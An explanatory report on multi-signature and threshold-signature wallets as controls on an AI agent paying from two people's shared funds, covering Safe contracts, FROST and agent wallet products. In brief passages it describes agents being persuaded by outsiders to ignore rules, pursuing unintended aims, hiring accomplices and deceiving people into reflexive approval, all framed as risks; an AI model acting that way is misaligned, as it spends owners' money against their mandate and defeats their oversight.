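# Multi-signature wallets and threshold approval for shared funds used by an AI agent

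## Shared money and an AI agent that can spend it

A multi-signature wallet is an account for digital money that releases a payment only after several separate keys have signed it. Companies, clubs and online groups use these wallets so that no single member can empty a common fund. The wallets rely on threshold approval, which means that any m of n listed parties can release a payment. AI agents have recently begun to spend money too. An agent here is a system built on a large language model that carries out instructions given in ordinary language by using software tools, some of which move money. When the money has several owners, they have to decide whose instructions the agent may follow.

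The people who own money together are its holders. Their mandate is the standing instruction on whose approval the account needs before it pays. An either-to-sign mandate requires approval from any one holder, while a both-to-sign mandate requires it from every holder. With three or more holders, a both-to-sign mandate is called all-to-sign.

### Ana, Ben and the 6,000

Ana and Ben share 12,000 USDC, a token that the company Circle issues and redeems for one US dollar each. An AI agent pays their bills from this money under an either-to-sign mandate, which means that a message from either of them is enough. Ben tells the agent to send 6,000 USDC to his brother. Ana does not know about it and would have refused.

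The agent has an instruction from someone with full authority to give it. If it pays, it has done its job as the mandate defines it, and Ana finds out when she sees the balance. If it declines, it needs a reason, and any reason it could give would be an opinion about a quarrel between Ana and Ben. It would have to decide whether a gift to a brother counts as a household expense. Because the sum is exactly half of the pot, it would also have to decide whether Ben is spending his own share or whether nobody has a share until the rent is paid. A bookkeeper who had known the couple for years might guess well, but neither holder asked the agent to guess, and Ben could fairly complain that it had overruled him without authority.

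If the agent asks Ana first and she says no, it faces the same choice as before, because it still has one valid instruction and her objection carries no weight under an either-to-sign mandate. If her no is meant to stop the payment, then the payment needed her yes, and the couple already have a both-to-sign mandate for it, whether or not they wrote it down. A softer rule, such as "check with both of us about anything unusual", reduces how much the agent has to judge but still leaves it to decide what is unusual.

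An agent's speed makes this worse. Either-to-sign has always allowed one holder to surprise the other, but people take time to act. Ben would have had to log in, find his brother's details and type them, and a human bookkeeper might have left the job until morning. Those delays weren't designed as a safeguard, but they gave the other holder some time to object. An agent can go from message to payment in seconds, so the mandate ends up favouring whichever holder instructs it first. When Ana objects the next day, she can affect only the 6,000 that is left. Her best move under the same mandate may be to tell the agent to put the remainder somewhere Ben cannot touch, which the agent has equal authority to do.

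If both Ana and Ben must sign, the agent prepares the payment, Ben approves it, and the money doesn't move until Ana approves it too. The agent doesn't have to judge whether a payment to a brother is acceptable. The drawback is that the electricity bill also has to wait for Ana's approval.

### Keys, signatures and finality

Whether a mandate holds depends on who controls the keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a blockchain as a system that a group of computers run together, agreeing on its current state. For USDC, that state includes a table of addresses and balances. The computers check a digital signature on each order to change the table, and no person reviews the order.

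A signature starts from a private key, which is a secret number. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs programs, and on the many networks modelled on it, the key has 256 bits. That gives about 10^77 possibilities, far too many to guess. Software computes a public key K from the private key k, and nobody knows a feasible way to reverse the calculation. The account's address is a shortened form of K. To pay, the wallet software writes a message m containing the sum, the recipient and a one-time number that stops anyone from submitting the same order twice. It then computes a signature s from k and m. Anyone who has K can confirm that s fits m without learning k. If somebody changes the sum from 6,000 to 6,001 after the signing, the check fails. A blockchain transaction is a signed order that the network has accepted into its record.

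x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services as it uses them, separates signing a payment from submitting it. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the payer signs an authorisation for a USDC transfer, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it and pays the network's fee. They identify the payer by looking for the signer, as the party that consented. That is the right way to trace a payment, but consent here means only that a certain key produced a signature. If the agent controls the only key to Ana and Ben's pot, its signature on the 6,000 is valid, and the public record would look the same if Ana had agreed.

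An agent's keys may permit payments that its mandate forbids. A couple may tell their agent to get both their approvals every time, but if its key alone can move the money, the rule exists only in its instructions, which the agent may misread or an outsider may persuade it to ignore. A smart account can close this gap because it is a blockchain account run by a program, which can limit who may spend what and require two particular signatures for a payment. If Ana's signature is required, a payment without it fails, whatever the agent has concluded about the merits. However, Allen and colleagues point out that a blockchain aims to run a program exactly as written, which doesn't ensure that the program matches what its users meant. If Ana and Ben put the wrong rule into the account, the network will still apply it.

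Finality is the point after which the network's rules no longer let anyone drop or reorder a transaction. Some blockchains reach it in seconds. Ethereum normally takes about 15 minutes, and people who receive large sums in Bitcoin usually wait about an hour before relying on the money. Ana can't use this interval to cancel the payment. Once a block (a batch of accepted transactions) includes it, she has no right to withdraw it and no institution she can ask to reverse it. Ben's brother can choose to return the 6,000 by making a new payment.

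### Agent wallets in late 2026

An agent wallet is an account together with the tools that let an agent spend from it. The American crypto exchange Coinbase launched one in February 2026. In the announcement, *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) complain that agents have to wait for human approval at every financial decision. Their wallet lets the owner set permissions beforehand, so that an agent that finds a better return at three in the morning can move the funds at once. Coinbase keeps the private keys in its own secured hardware and never exposes them to the language model, and the owner can cap what the agent spends. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports further caps, per trade and per 24 hours, that Coinbase announced in November for agents connected to a customer's trading account. All these controls limit how much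 an agent may spend, but they do not determine which of two owners may instruct it. Requiring joint approval would bring back some of the waiting that Reppel and Nickerson wanted to remove.

It is hard to say how many people use such wallets. Most of the public figures concern x402, because its payments are visible on the blockchain. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs on 9 September, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three networks since May 2025, worth about 52.7 million dollars. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers left 25.62 million dollars. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or very roughly 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars. After its own adjustments, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402 volume since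 the launch at about 15.0 million dollars.

The raw count is unreliable because inflating it costs almost nothing. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, a network that Coinbase started. In 21.2% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. In another 63.8%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster of linked wallets. Reproducing the entire count would cost about $355,583 in fees, which facilitators cover instead of the payers.

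In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million payments from 16,892 buyers on Base, in a 30-day reading taken at the start of August. The average payment was 5.5 cents. They also found 386,665 agent identities in a public registry, though registration doesn't prove use. They classified 377 problem reports from developers of agent software, and the largest group, 118 reports, concerned missing security controls.

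Most of this evidence doesn't cover cases like Ana and Ben's. Ben's 6,000 is more than 100,000 times the average payment on Base. Hodge estimates that the agents he could identify pay roughly 5,000 to 11,000 dollars a month in total, so this one transfer would be comparable to a month of payments by all of them. Even his looser test counts only payers whose payments average less than a dollar, which would exclude an agent that paid the rent. The figures show that agents can pay and that many payments go through without any human looking at them. They are little help in estimating how many households or small groups let an agent spend large amounts of shared money, partly because nobody can tell from an address alone whether one person owns it or two.

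### Payments that nobody can take back

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that cryptocurrency payments by AI agents pose a special danger. Ordinary money passes through banks, which can monitor or hold a payment, freeze the account, and often reverse a mistake. Blockchains are designed to work without that central point of control. Agents make errors, can be compromised by attackers, sometimes pursue aims their owners never intended, and work at a scale no person can match. Marino and Juels argue that this combination produces harms that are unusually hard to stop or undo. They also warn that addresses do not carry names, which makes a harmful agent hard to trace, and that self-executing contracts let an agent hire accomplices who do not need to trust it.

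One clear example is an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone 100 dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. There was no bank involved to question the amount.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. Marino and Juels concede several exceptions. The issuers of some dollar tokens can freeze or confiscate funds. Exchanges, where people turn tokens into ordinary money, often know who their customers are. The operators of Ethereum have rolled back its record at least once. Some critics see only old blockchain harms carried out by a new executor. Marino and Juels reply that the agents' scale and their tendency to err or go astray make the combination new.

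The critics have a point about shared money. If Ben held a key that could spend alone, he could have sent the 6,000 himself, and the payment would have been just as final. Ana also knows who has the money, so nameless addresses are hardly a problem here. But an agent acts immediately on a single message, without anyone having to look again. It can also make a payment that neither holder wanted, as Lobstar Wilde did. Marino and Juels want researchers to explore, among other protections, multi-signature wallets that need the signature of a human or a more trusted agent. They also warn that agents might deceive people into approving by reflex, so a second signature helps only if the signer reads what they are signing.

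### Four tests for a shared account

Four tests can be used to compare arrangements. The first is consent, meaning that the holders whose approval the mandate requires actually gave it. Ben's transfer passes this test under an either-to-sign mandate, which doesn't require Ana's approval. Under a both-to-sign mandate, it would fail if Ben had signed with Ana's key while she was asleep, even though both signatures would be valid.

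Reach is whether the holders can still get at their money when something ordinary goes wrong. An either-to-sign account provides this, because Ben can still pay the rent if Ana loses her phone. If the account needs both signatures and has no spare key, the same loss locks up all 12,000.

Approval takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on the payment. Waiting a day to send money to a brother usually does little harm, but waiting a day for a 5-cent data request defeats the purpose of having an agent. If the rent waits a few days, there may be a late fee. The usual compromise is a spending cap, which lets small payments through with fewer approvals.

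Recovery is what the holders can get back after a wrong payment. On a blockchain, the starting assumption is that they can recover nothing unless the recipient agrees, a court orders it, or a company with power over the token intervenes. Freezing the brother's address would stop him from spending the 6,000, but would not by itself return it to the shared fund. Ana has a fair chance of recovering it if he is solvent and on speaking terms with her. If the agent had got one character of the address wrong and paid an account to which nobody has the key, she and Ben would have no one to ask for the money back.

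## Multi-signature wallets: an account that counts signatures

Ana and Ben can rarely reverse a payment, so any check has to happen before the money moves. A multi-signature wallet builds that check into the account. Bitcoin offered such wallets several years before Ethereum existed. Its version is short enough to write out in full, and the kind of account that can hold Ana and Ben's USDC works on the same principle.

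### Bitcoin's list of keys

Bitcoin keeps no running balance for each user. It records separate amounts of bitcoin, and a short program called a script locks each one. Anyone who wants to spend an amount must supply data that satisfies its script. An ordinary script asks for one signature. A multi-signature script lists n public keys and asks for m signatures:

`m [key 1] ... [key n] n OP_CHECKMULTISIG`

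The last item is an instruction to compare the signatures with the listed keys. If the list holds Ana's and Ben's keys and both numbers are 2, the money can't be spent until both have signed. The spender also has to add a meaningless extra value, because a bug in the instruction makes it remove one item too many.

Bitcoin's software could already run this instruction in 2011, but it treated such transactions as non-standard, which made it hard to get them into a block. *M-of-N Standard Transactions* (Andresen, 2011) proposed making them standard for lists of up to three keys. It is Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP) 11, dated 18 October 2011. One of its two examples is a 2-of-3 escrow, in which any two of the buyer, the seller and an arbiter can release the money. The other example resembles the situation of a household with an AI agent. One signature comes from the user's computer, which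 may be compromised, and the other from a company that first asks the user whether the payment is genuine. Andresen advised customers to insist on a copy of the company's key, so that they could still spend if the company went out of business.

Under BIP 11, anyone paying into a shared wallet had to write out its whole script, so Ana's employer would have needed both public keys and the threshold to pay her salary. *Pay to Script Hash* (Andresen, 2012), published as BIP 16 and dated 3 January 2012, requires the spender to supply the script instead. The employer locks the money to a 20-byte hash, which is a short fingerprint of the script. When Ana and Ben spend the money, they supply the script along with their signatures, and the network checks that the script matches the hash before running it. BIP 16 also allowed longer lists of keys. A script can have at most 520 bytes, each key takes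 up 34 and the rest of the script takes 3, so 15 keys fit.

BIP 16 changed the rules for valid blocks, so it needed support from more than half of the computing power that produces them. The switch was first planned for 15 February 2012, but support was still below half on 27 February (Andresen, 2012, *BIP 16 status update*). By mid-March, support measured over a week had reached 54%, and the rules have applied to all blocks dated from 1 April 2012.

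The script's fingerprint also fixes the rule. If Ana replaces her key, the script and its fingerprint change, so the couple have to send all the money to a new address. A smart account avoids this by storing the list of keys as data that the signers can edit.

### One payment through a Safe

Safe is a multi-signature smart account for Ethereum and similar networks. Safe Labs' *What is a multisig wallet* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely deployed, and names Squads on Solana and Casa on Bitcoin as alternatives. Stefan George and Richard Meissner wrote Safe's core program, and the sequence below follows version 1.5.0.

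The account stores a list of addresses and a threshold, which can be any number from one to the length of the list. Safe calls the people or programs behind these addresses "owners", but this report calls them signers, and the list does not affect who legally owns the money. Ana and Ben list their two addresses and set the threshold to 2. According to the Safe Foundation's documentation, the account has no private key, so the program has to do all the checking.

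Ben now wants the 6,000 USDC for his brother, and the agent prepares a draft. It has ten fields, including a recipient, a value, a block of data and a nonce, a one-time number that prevents reuse and in a Safe is a simple counter. The value field covers only ETH, Ethereum's own currency, so for a USDC payment the value is zero and the recipient field contains the address of the USDC program. The data field contains an instruction to that program, with the brother's address and the amount of 6,000. Ana depends on her wallet software to translate this into readable form, and thieves have robbed Safe users by showing them a false translation. Another field determines whether the account sends an instruction to an outside program or runs that program's code as if it were its own. Running the code is far more dangerous.

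The signers don't sign the fields one by one. Software reduces the draft to a single 256-bit number, the transaction hash, and they sign that. George and Meissner, in *Safe*, build it in two layers. Leaving out some fixed labels, and writing H for the hash function:

d = H(network number, account address)

h = H(d, H(recipient, value, H(data), operation, fee fields, nonce))

Nobody knows a practical way to find two different drafts with the same h, so a signature on h commits the signer to every field. Because d contains the network and the account, Ana's signature for this account is not valid on any other account that she and Ben share.

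Suppose the account has made seven payments, numbered 0 to 6. The next nonce is 7. Ben signs h, and his wallet uploads the signature to a queue service that Safe runs. Ana finds the draft there and can add her own signature. All this happens off the blockchain and costs nothing. The service can't forge a signature, but if it is offline, the couple have to pass their signatures to each other by some other route. With two signatures in hand, anyone can submit the payment to the network, including the agent, because the contract doesn't require the sender to be on the list. (A contract, on a blockchain, is a program stored there.)

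The contract then computes h again from the submitted fields, using its own current counter as the nonce rather than accepting one from the sender, and raises the counter by one. Each signature is 65 bytes, so at a threshold of 2 the contract requires at least 130 bytes. From each signature and h, it calculates the address that must have signed. Each address has to be on the owner list and numerically higher than the one before it. This ordering lets the contract confirm with little computation that the signers are distinct, since the same address can't appear twice in a rising sequence. If Ben submits the payment himself, the contract counts that as his approval, and he puts a marker with his address where his signature would go.

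| What someone submits | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ben's signature alone | Fails: 65 bytes of signatures where the contract needs 130 |
| Ben's signature twice | Fails: the second address is no higher than the first |
| Signatures from Ben and his brother | Fails: the brother's address is not on the list |
| Both holders' signatures, with the sum changed to 9,000 | Fails: h is different, so the calculation gives addresses that are not on the list |
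| Both holders' signatures on the original draft | Pays 6,000, and the counter moves to 8 |
| The same draft and signatures again | Fails: the contract now computes h with nonce 8 |

### What Ana cannot take back

The nonce determines how often and in what order the account pays, but the draft has no expiry date. If Ana signs on Monday and regrets it on Tuesday, her signature is still valid. Deleting the draft from the queue may not help, because Ben may have a copy. An approval recorded on the blockchain instead would also last forever, according to Safe's *approveHash* reference page. To make her signature unusable, the account has to use nonce 7 for a different transaction, after which the contract will never again compute the h that she signed. At 2-of-2, that replacement also needs Ben's signature, so Ana can block a payment by withholding her signature but can't stop it on her own once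 she has signed.

An approved payment that fails can also go through later. Suppose both have signed a 6,000 USDC transfer, but the account holds only 5,000 when the agent submits it. Because the draft's fee settings are zero, the contract undoes everything, including the nonce's increase from 7 to 8, so the signatures stay valid. If Ana's salary arrives a week later and the couple haven't used nonce 7 for something else, anyone with the signed draft can submit it again and send the 6,000 USDC.

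### Changing the signers or the threshold

The contract accepts a change to the owner list or the threshold only from the account itself. Ana and Ben have to draft the change as a transaction from the account to itself and both sign it, as they would a payment. Such a change has to require at least as many signatures as a payment, because if Ben alone could lower the threshold to 1, he could then send the 6,000 on his own signature, and the both-to-sign mandate would not protect Ana.

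The Safe contract uses the same threshold for spending money and changing signers, so any two signers in a 2-of-3 account can remove the third and divide the money between them. In a 2-of-2 account, neither Ana nor Ben can remove the other, but if either loses a key, they can't replace it because that would require the lost key's signature.

A change to the list of signers can weaken the mandate without appearing to. Suppose Ben suggests adding a spare key in case one of them loses a phone. If the threshold stays at 2 and Ben keeps the spare, he has two of the three keys and can pay alone. Whoever adds a signer must also set the new threshold, and the sample code on Safe's *addOwnerWithThreshold* reference page sets it to 1. If Ana and Ben approved a draft copied from that sample, that single approval would make their account either-to-sign.

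The new rule also applies to drafts already in the queue, because the contract checks the list and the threshold when it pays, not when people sign. Once Ana replaces her key, signatures from her old one no longer count. But if the couple lower the threshold to 1, a draft that Ben signed months ago and Ana never approved becomes payable as soon as its nonce comes up.

### Modules and guards

The core contract supports only one kind of rule, which requires m of n signatures for every transaction. It can't let either holder pay the electricity bill while requiring both to sign for a gift to a brother. The signers have to attach another program if they want rules that vary by payment.

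A module is a program that can pay from the account without the signers' signatures. The signers approve it once, with a jointly signed transaction that adds its address to a list of enabled modules. After that, when someone calls the module, it checks its own rules and triggers the payment if they are met. The Safe Foundation lists common uses as recurring payments, periodic allowances and recovering access after a lost key. An allowance module is the usual way to give an agent a spending limit.

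Any limits on what a module can do have to be in the module itself, because the account checks only that the order comes from an address on its list. George and Meissner, in *Module Manager*, describe modules as having "unlimited access" and warn that a malicious one can take over the account completely. For example, it could order the account to change its list of owners. The code doesn't check that a module is a program. If Ana and Ben enabled the plain address of their agent's key as a module, the agent could send all 12,000 anywhere on its own signature, while the account still displayed a threshold of 2 out of 2. Safe Labs writes that modules add their functions "all without removing the core signing requirement", but that is true only of payments that don't go through a module. Once Ana and Ben have jointly enabled a module, the account doesn't require their signatures for payments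 made through it.

A guard, by contrast, can block a payment that has enough signatures but can't release one that has too few. Before a payment, the contract passes the guard the signatures, the sender's address and every field of the draft except the nonce. It calls the guard again afterwards so the guard can check the result. Ana and Ben could use a guard to refuse any recipient outside a list of known payees, which would stop a mistyped address even if both missed it.

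In principle, a guard could also vary the number of signatures. The couple could set the threshold to 1 and have the guard require two signatures for any payment above 500 USDC. The guard would also have to require two signatures for any change to the signers, the modules or the guard itself. Otherwise, Ben could remove the guard with only his own signature and then make the payment.

Ordinary guards don't check payments made through modules. Version 1.5.0 has a separate slot for a guard that checks them, so a couple who want their list of known payees to apply to the agent's allowance too have to fill both slots.

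The Safe Foundation warns that a faulty guard can lock the funds in the account. Removing a guard takes a jointly signed transaction, which must itself pass the faulty guard's checks. A module could bypass the guard, since the ordinary guard doesn't check module transactions, but the holders would have to enable the module beforehand.

### What the public record shows

Every payment that Ana and Ben sign together includes both signatures, and anyone can repeat the contract's calculation to get the two signers' addresses. A 2-of-2 account always gives the same pair, but in a 2-of-3 account the addresses show which two signers approved. They don't show whether the third refused, was asleep or never heard about the payment. An account that relies on key shares would show only one signature, so outsiders couldn't tell how many people were involved.

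The blockchain doesn't record several things the couple might later argue about. The signatures are sorted by address, so they don't show who signed first. Rejected drafts stay in the queue service. The draft has no field for its author, so an outsider can't tell whether Ben or the agent proposed the 6,000. If a module makes the payment, the record names the module and includes no holder's signature.

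On Bitcoin, outsiders see only the hash of a BIP 16 script until someone spends the money. The spender then has to publish the script, which reveals every public key listed in it, including those of signers who did not sign the transaction.

### What joint approval costs in fees

Drafting and signing are free, so a second approval doesn't add a second fee. Safe's *Gas-less Signatures* describes the usual arrangement, in which the last signer adds a signature and submits everything in one transaction, so the other signers need no ETH. The fee depends on how much computing the transaction takes, measured in units called gas, and on the price of gas, which varies with demand and between networks. Each extra signature adds 65 bytes of data, one address calculation and one look-up in the owner list. Approving on the blockchain costs more because each approval is a transaction with its own fee.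 The couple also pay once to create the account, but Safe keeps this cost low by having new accounts share one copy of the code instead of each storing its own. On Bitcoin, the fee depends on the transaction's size, so a longer list of keys makes each payment more expensive.

The account can pay back whoever submitted the transaction, in ETH or in a token such as USDC, which helps if the agent does the submitting and has no money of its own. The draft sets the terms of this refund:

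refund = (gas used + base gas) × gas price

Base gas is an allowance for overheads, and whoever writes the draft chooses it. George and Meissner's code limits the gas price only when the refund is in ETH, and it never limits the base gas. Because USDC has six decimal places, a draft refunded in USDC with a base gas of 6 billion and a gas price of 1 would send about 6,000 USDC to the refund address, on top of the payment. The transaction hash covers these fields, so nobody can change them after Ana has signed, but she would have to check them as well as the payee and the sum.

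## Threshold signatures: one signature made from several key shares

A threshold signature is a single ordinary signature that the signers' devices compute together. The blockchain checks only that signature, whereas a Safe checks a separate one from each signer. Ana and Ben each have a share of one private key, and neither of their devices ever has the whole key. Several companies that sell wallets for AI agents use this method, which they usually call MPC (multi-party computation).

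### A secret on a line

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic idea in 1979. Suppose the private key k is just 7 and the couple want three shares, any two of which are enough. Ana gets one, Ben gets one and the third goes on a spare phone. They hide the key on a line that has height 7 at x = 0 and a random slope, here 5:

f(x) = 7 + 5x

Ana's share is the line's height at x = 1, which is 12. Ben's is 17, at x = 2, and the spare phone stores 22, at x = 3. Two points determine a line, so any two shares give its height at x = 0:

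- Ana and Ben: 2 × 12 − 17 = 7
- Ana and the spare: (3 × 12 − 22) / 2 = 7
- Ben and the spare: 3 × 17 − 2 × 22 = 7

A single point doesn't determine the line. In this simplified example, Ana could still infer that the key is below 12, because the line rises to her point. Real systems prevent this by making the numbers wrap around at a very large prime, as hours do on a clock, so every possible key fits her share equally well. A threshold of three needs a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

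### Signing without the key

Pooling two shares recovers the key on one machine. If that machine is Ben's laptop, he can make every later payment alone. Threshold signing avoids this by using each share on the machine that holds it.

The method is simplest for a type of signature named after Claus Schnorr. The signer picks a fresh secret number u. Let G be a fixed public starting point, so that the public key is K = k × G, and let R = u × G. A hash of R, K and the payment gives a number c. The signature consists of R and

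z = u + c × k

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that z × G equals R + c × K. Cryptographers call u a nonce, but unlike the counter in a Safe, it has to stay secret.

Two people can each compute part of z because the formula only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers. Say c is 4, Ana's secret number is 9 and Ben's is 6. When they sign together, the multipliers for their shares are 2 and −1, as in the first recovery sum above.

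- Ana computes 9 + 4 × 2 × 12 = 105
- Ben computes 6 + 4 × (−1) × 17 = −62
- The total is 43

A single signer with the whole key and u = 15 would have got 15 + 4 × 7, which is also 43. Ana's 105 doesn't reveal her share, because nobody else knows the 9 that went into it. But she must never reuse that 9. If she did, and c were 5 the next time, she would send 129, which differs from 105 by 24, twice her share.

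### FROST in order

FROST is a threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, sets out the signing steps in full. It represents the consensus of an internet research group and is not a formal standard. Besides the signers, the protocol has a coordinator, which picks who will sign, passes messages between them and adds up the results. The coordinator needs no secrets, so Ana and Ben's agent could do this job without gaining any power to pay.

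**Shared key generation.** Somebody has to create the line first, and Connolly and colleagues leave the choice of method open. A trusted dealer can draw it, hand out the shares and delete everything, but a dishonest dealer could keep the key. The dealer publishes 7 × G and 5 × G so that participants can detect inconsistent shares. Ben checks that 17 × G equals the first plus twice the second. In the method without a dealer, each participant draws a line and sends every other participant one point on it, then adds up the points for their own position. If Ana draws 2 + x, Ben draws 4 + 3x and the spare phone draws 1 + x, the sum is 7 + 5x. The key is 7, but no one ever sees it. Ana's share is 3 + 7 + 2 = 12.

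In **round one**, each chosen signer i generates two secret one-time numbers, d and e, and sends the coordinator their public versions, the commitments D = d × G and E = e × G. The signers can do this before anyone knows what the payment will be.

**Round two: signature shares.** The coordinator sends each signer the payment and the full list of commitments. From these and the public key, each signer computes a binding factor b for every participant by hashing. Adding D + b × E for all the signers gives R, and hashing R, K and the payment gives c. Signer i then returns

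z(i) = d + b × e + c × w × k(i)

where k(i) is the signer's share and w is the multiplier, 2 for Ana and −1 for Ben. The term d + b × e takes the place of the single secret number in the toy example. The binding factor changes if anyone alters the payment or a single commitment, so a signature share that Ana made for 6,000 is useless for 9,000. It also blocks forgeries that worked against earlier schemes of this kind. After signing, Ana's device must delete d and e.

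**Aggregation.** The coordinator adds the signature shares to get z and checks the finished signature against K. If the check fails, it can test each signature share to find the bad one. If Ben stops halfway, the attempt fails and the coordinator has to start again with Ana and the spare phone, whereas in a Safe, Ana's signature would still be valid.

### Why ECDSA is harder to split

Ordinary Ethereum accounts and many Bitcoin addresses don't accept Schnorr signatures. They use an older type called ECDSA, in which z = (h + r × k) / u, where h is the hash of the payment and r is a public number computed from u. The division makes this hard to compute from separate shares. *Improving security for users of decentralized exchanges through multiparty computation* (2021) explains that no single party may know u, since that party could work out the private key from the finished signature, yet the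 formula requires the inverse of u. If Ana's share of u is 9 and Ben's is 6, they need 1/15, which they can't get by adding 1/9 and 1/6. They also have to multiply the result by a key that neither of them knows. Threshold ECDSA protocols therefore include extra steps in which the parties multiply secret numbers without revealing them. Efficient versions came much later than those for Schnorr. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (Gerhart, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven such protocols, dated 2016 to 2022. If Ana and Ben keep their USDC in an ordinary Ethereum account, they need a threshold ECDSA protocol instead of FROST.

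### Compared with a multi-signature wallet

A threshold signature is the same size for two signers or twenty, so the network fee doesn't rise with each extra signer as it does in a multi-signature wallet. The signers' own machines do the extra computing, which can be slight. Gerhart and colleagues built a threshold scheme called Iceberg for Lightning, a network on which pairs of users update a shared Bitcoin balance without recording each payment on the blockchain. A four-member group added 3.8 milliseconds, or 6.7%, to the computing time for a payment, far less than the time Ana and Ben would take to check their phones.

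The drawback of using an ordinary account is that it runs no program, so it can't have the modules and guards of a Safe. If the couple want a list of known payees or a lower threshold for the electricity bill, that rule has to be built into the software of someone who holds a key share.

Because outsiders see only one signature, a thief can't tell how many devices to break into, but the couple also loses evidence they might want. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, a 2023 paper, distinguishes accountable threshold signatures, which reveal every signer, from private ones, which reveal neither the signers nor the threshold. It also describes a 2022 scheme by Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo that combines the two, so that the public learns nothing but someone with a secret tracing key can identify who signed. A finished FROST signature can't be traced this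 way. The coordinator can check who contributed during signing, and could keep a log. If a wallet company runs the coordinator, Ana would have to ask the company for proof that she never approved the 6,000, whereas a 2-of-3 Safe records which two keys signed.

Threshold shares look most attractive when a signer needs replacing, at least compared with Bitcoin's script wallets, which need a new address for every new key. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares* explains that a FROST group can add or exclude members, restore a lost share or change its threshold while keeping the same public key. At least a threshold of participants must cooperate, and sometimes all of them, so a couple with a 2-of-2 key can't repair a lost share. The documentation of *frost-core 3.0.0*, a FROST software library, says a group can refresh its shares to limit the damage from a stolen one or to remove a participant.

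Removing a share is only effective if the remaining holders delete their old shares. Suppose the spare phone goes missing, and Ana and Ben move to a new line, 7 + 2x, which gives them new shares of 9 and 11. The phone's 22 can't be combined with either to recover the key. But if Ben's old 17 survives in a backup, it still combines with the 22 to give 7, which is still the key. Ana and Ben therefore have to trust each other to have deleted the old shares. A Safe doesn't require that trust, because signatures from a removed key no longer count.

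### A signing threshold is not an approval quorum

Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it. For digital money, they suggest this might include checking that the payment is "allowed and intended by the relevant stakeholders". FROST cannot make this check itself. It produces a valid signature whenever enough shares take part, regardless of who or what started the signing.

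*ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an approval quorum, the number of authorised people who must agree to a payment, from a signing threshold, the number of key shares needed to produce the signature. Product descriptions tend to conflate the two. A company might require two officers to approve a transfer while its wallet requires key shares from a different number of servers. The officers may hold no key shares, and whoever runs the servers may have no authority to approve payments. A properly authorised payment must meet both requirements.

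The white paper comes from ChainIT, which sells such controls, and Tacl and colleagues caution that not all the components are generally available. In their design, the officers approve a hash of the exact payment, the system issues a single-use credential for it, and the signing machines recompute the hash before using their key shares. This prevents anyone from changing the payee between approval and signing, provided the machines work as intended.

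Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, similarly distinguishes who approved a payment from whether enough parties did. She says existing systems of this type rely on trusted code to count the approvals, so a thief who steals enough approvers' keys can authorize a payment. She proposes also giving each approver a share of a second secret. Enough approvers must combine their shares into a one-time code for the payment, which a thief can't produce from stolen approval keys. But this method works only where a program or secured hardware checks the code before the money moves, and an ordinary blockchain account has no such check.

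Ana and Ben can find out what a "2-of-3" wallet means for them by listing every pair of key shares and checking who can use each pair to sign.

| Where the three shares are | What the couple really have |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, and a company that signs for either of them | Either-to-sign, because Ben and the company are enough |
| Ana, Ben, and a company that waits for both of them | Both-to-sign, for as long as the company keeps to its rule |
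| Ben's login, Ben's phone and Ben's backup | Ben pays alone |
| The agent, Ben's phone, and a company that signs whatever the agent requests | The agent pays alone, and Ana has no say |

Even the numbers in the label can be misleading. Gerhart and colleagues call their four-member Lightning group "2-of-4", but three members have to be online to sign. The 2 refers to the group's security, meaning that one stolen share isn't enough to forge a signature.

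### Who has the shares in today's agent wallets

Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers Agent Wallets with 2-of-2 key management. They are a version of its user-controlled wallets, for which Circle runs both of the computers that hold the key shares. The user unlocks signing with a social login, an emailed code or a PIN. Circle promises that it can't move the money without the user's authorisation, and the agent never sees the shares. But Ana and Ben hold neither share, and a 2-of-2 signature doesn't show which of them agreed. Only someone with the login can authorise the agent, and they can do so alone.

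Another Circle product, developer-controlled wallets, comes closer to what the couple need. In one version, the customer runs one of the two computers and adds checks that decide whether that computer's key share takes part in signing. A developer could write a check that waits for both Ana and Ben to approve. That would give them an approval quorum, but it would depend on the developer's code, and neither of them would hold a key share.

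Cobo, a company that looks after digital assets, uses two separate pairs of key shares. According to Cobo's *MPC model*, the agent's machine and Cobo each hold one share of the first pair, which signs payments that the agent starts. Once the user connects a phone, the phone and Cobo hold a second pair, for payments that the user makes from the app. Cobo adds its part of a signature only if the payment passes the wallet's policy rules. For everyday payments, the agent's machine holds the user's share, so a person doesn't take part in every signature. Ana might expect otherwise from the launch announcement, Cobo (2026), which describes the shares as split between the user and Cobo.

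Neither pair has room for a second holder. If Ben connects his phone, he can pay with Cobo's help, the agent can pay within the rules, and Ana can do nothing. MPost's *Cobo Introduces AI-Focused Agentic Wallet To Enable Secure Autonomous Blockchain Transactions* mentions a mode in which the user must co-authorise transactions, but this also covers only one user. Cobo also advertises that the human can back up key shares and recover the full private key. This is a sensible way to protect a sole owner if the company fails, but it could leave one member of a couple able to pay without Cobo, the agent or the other holder.

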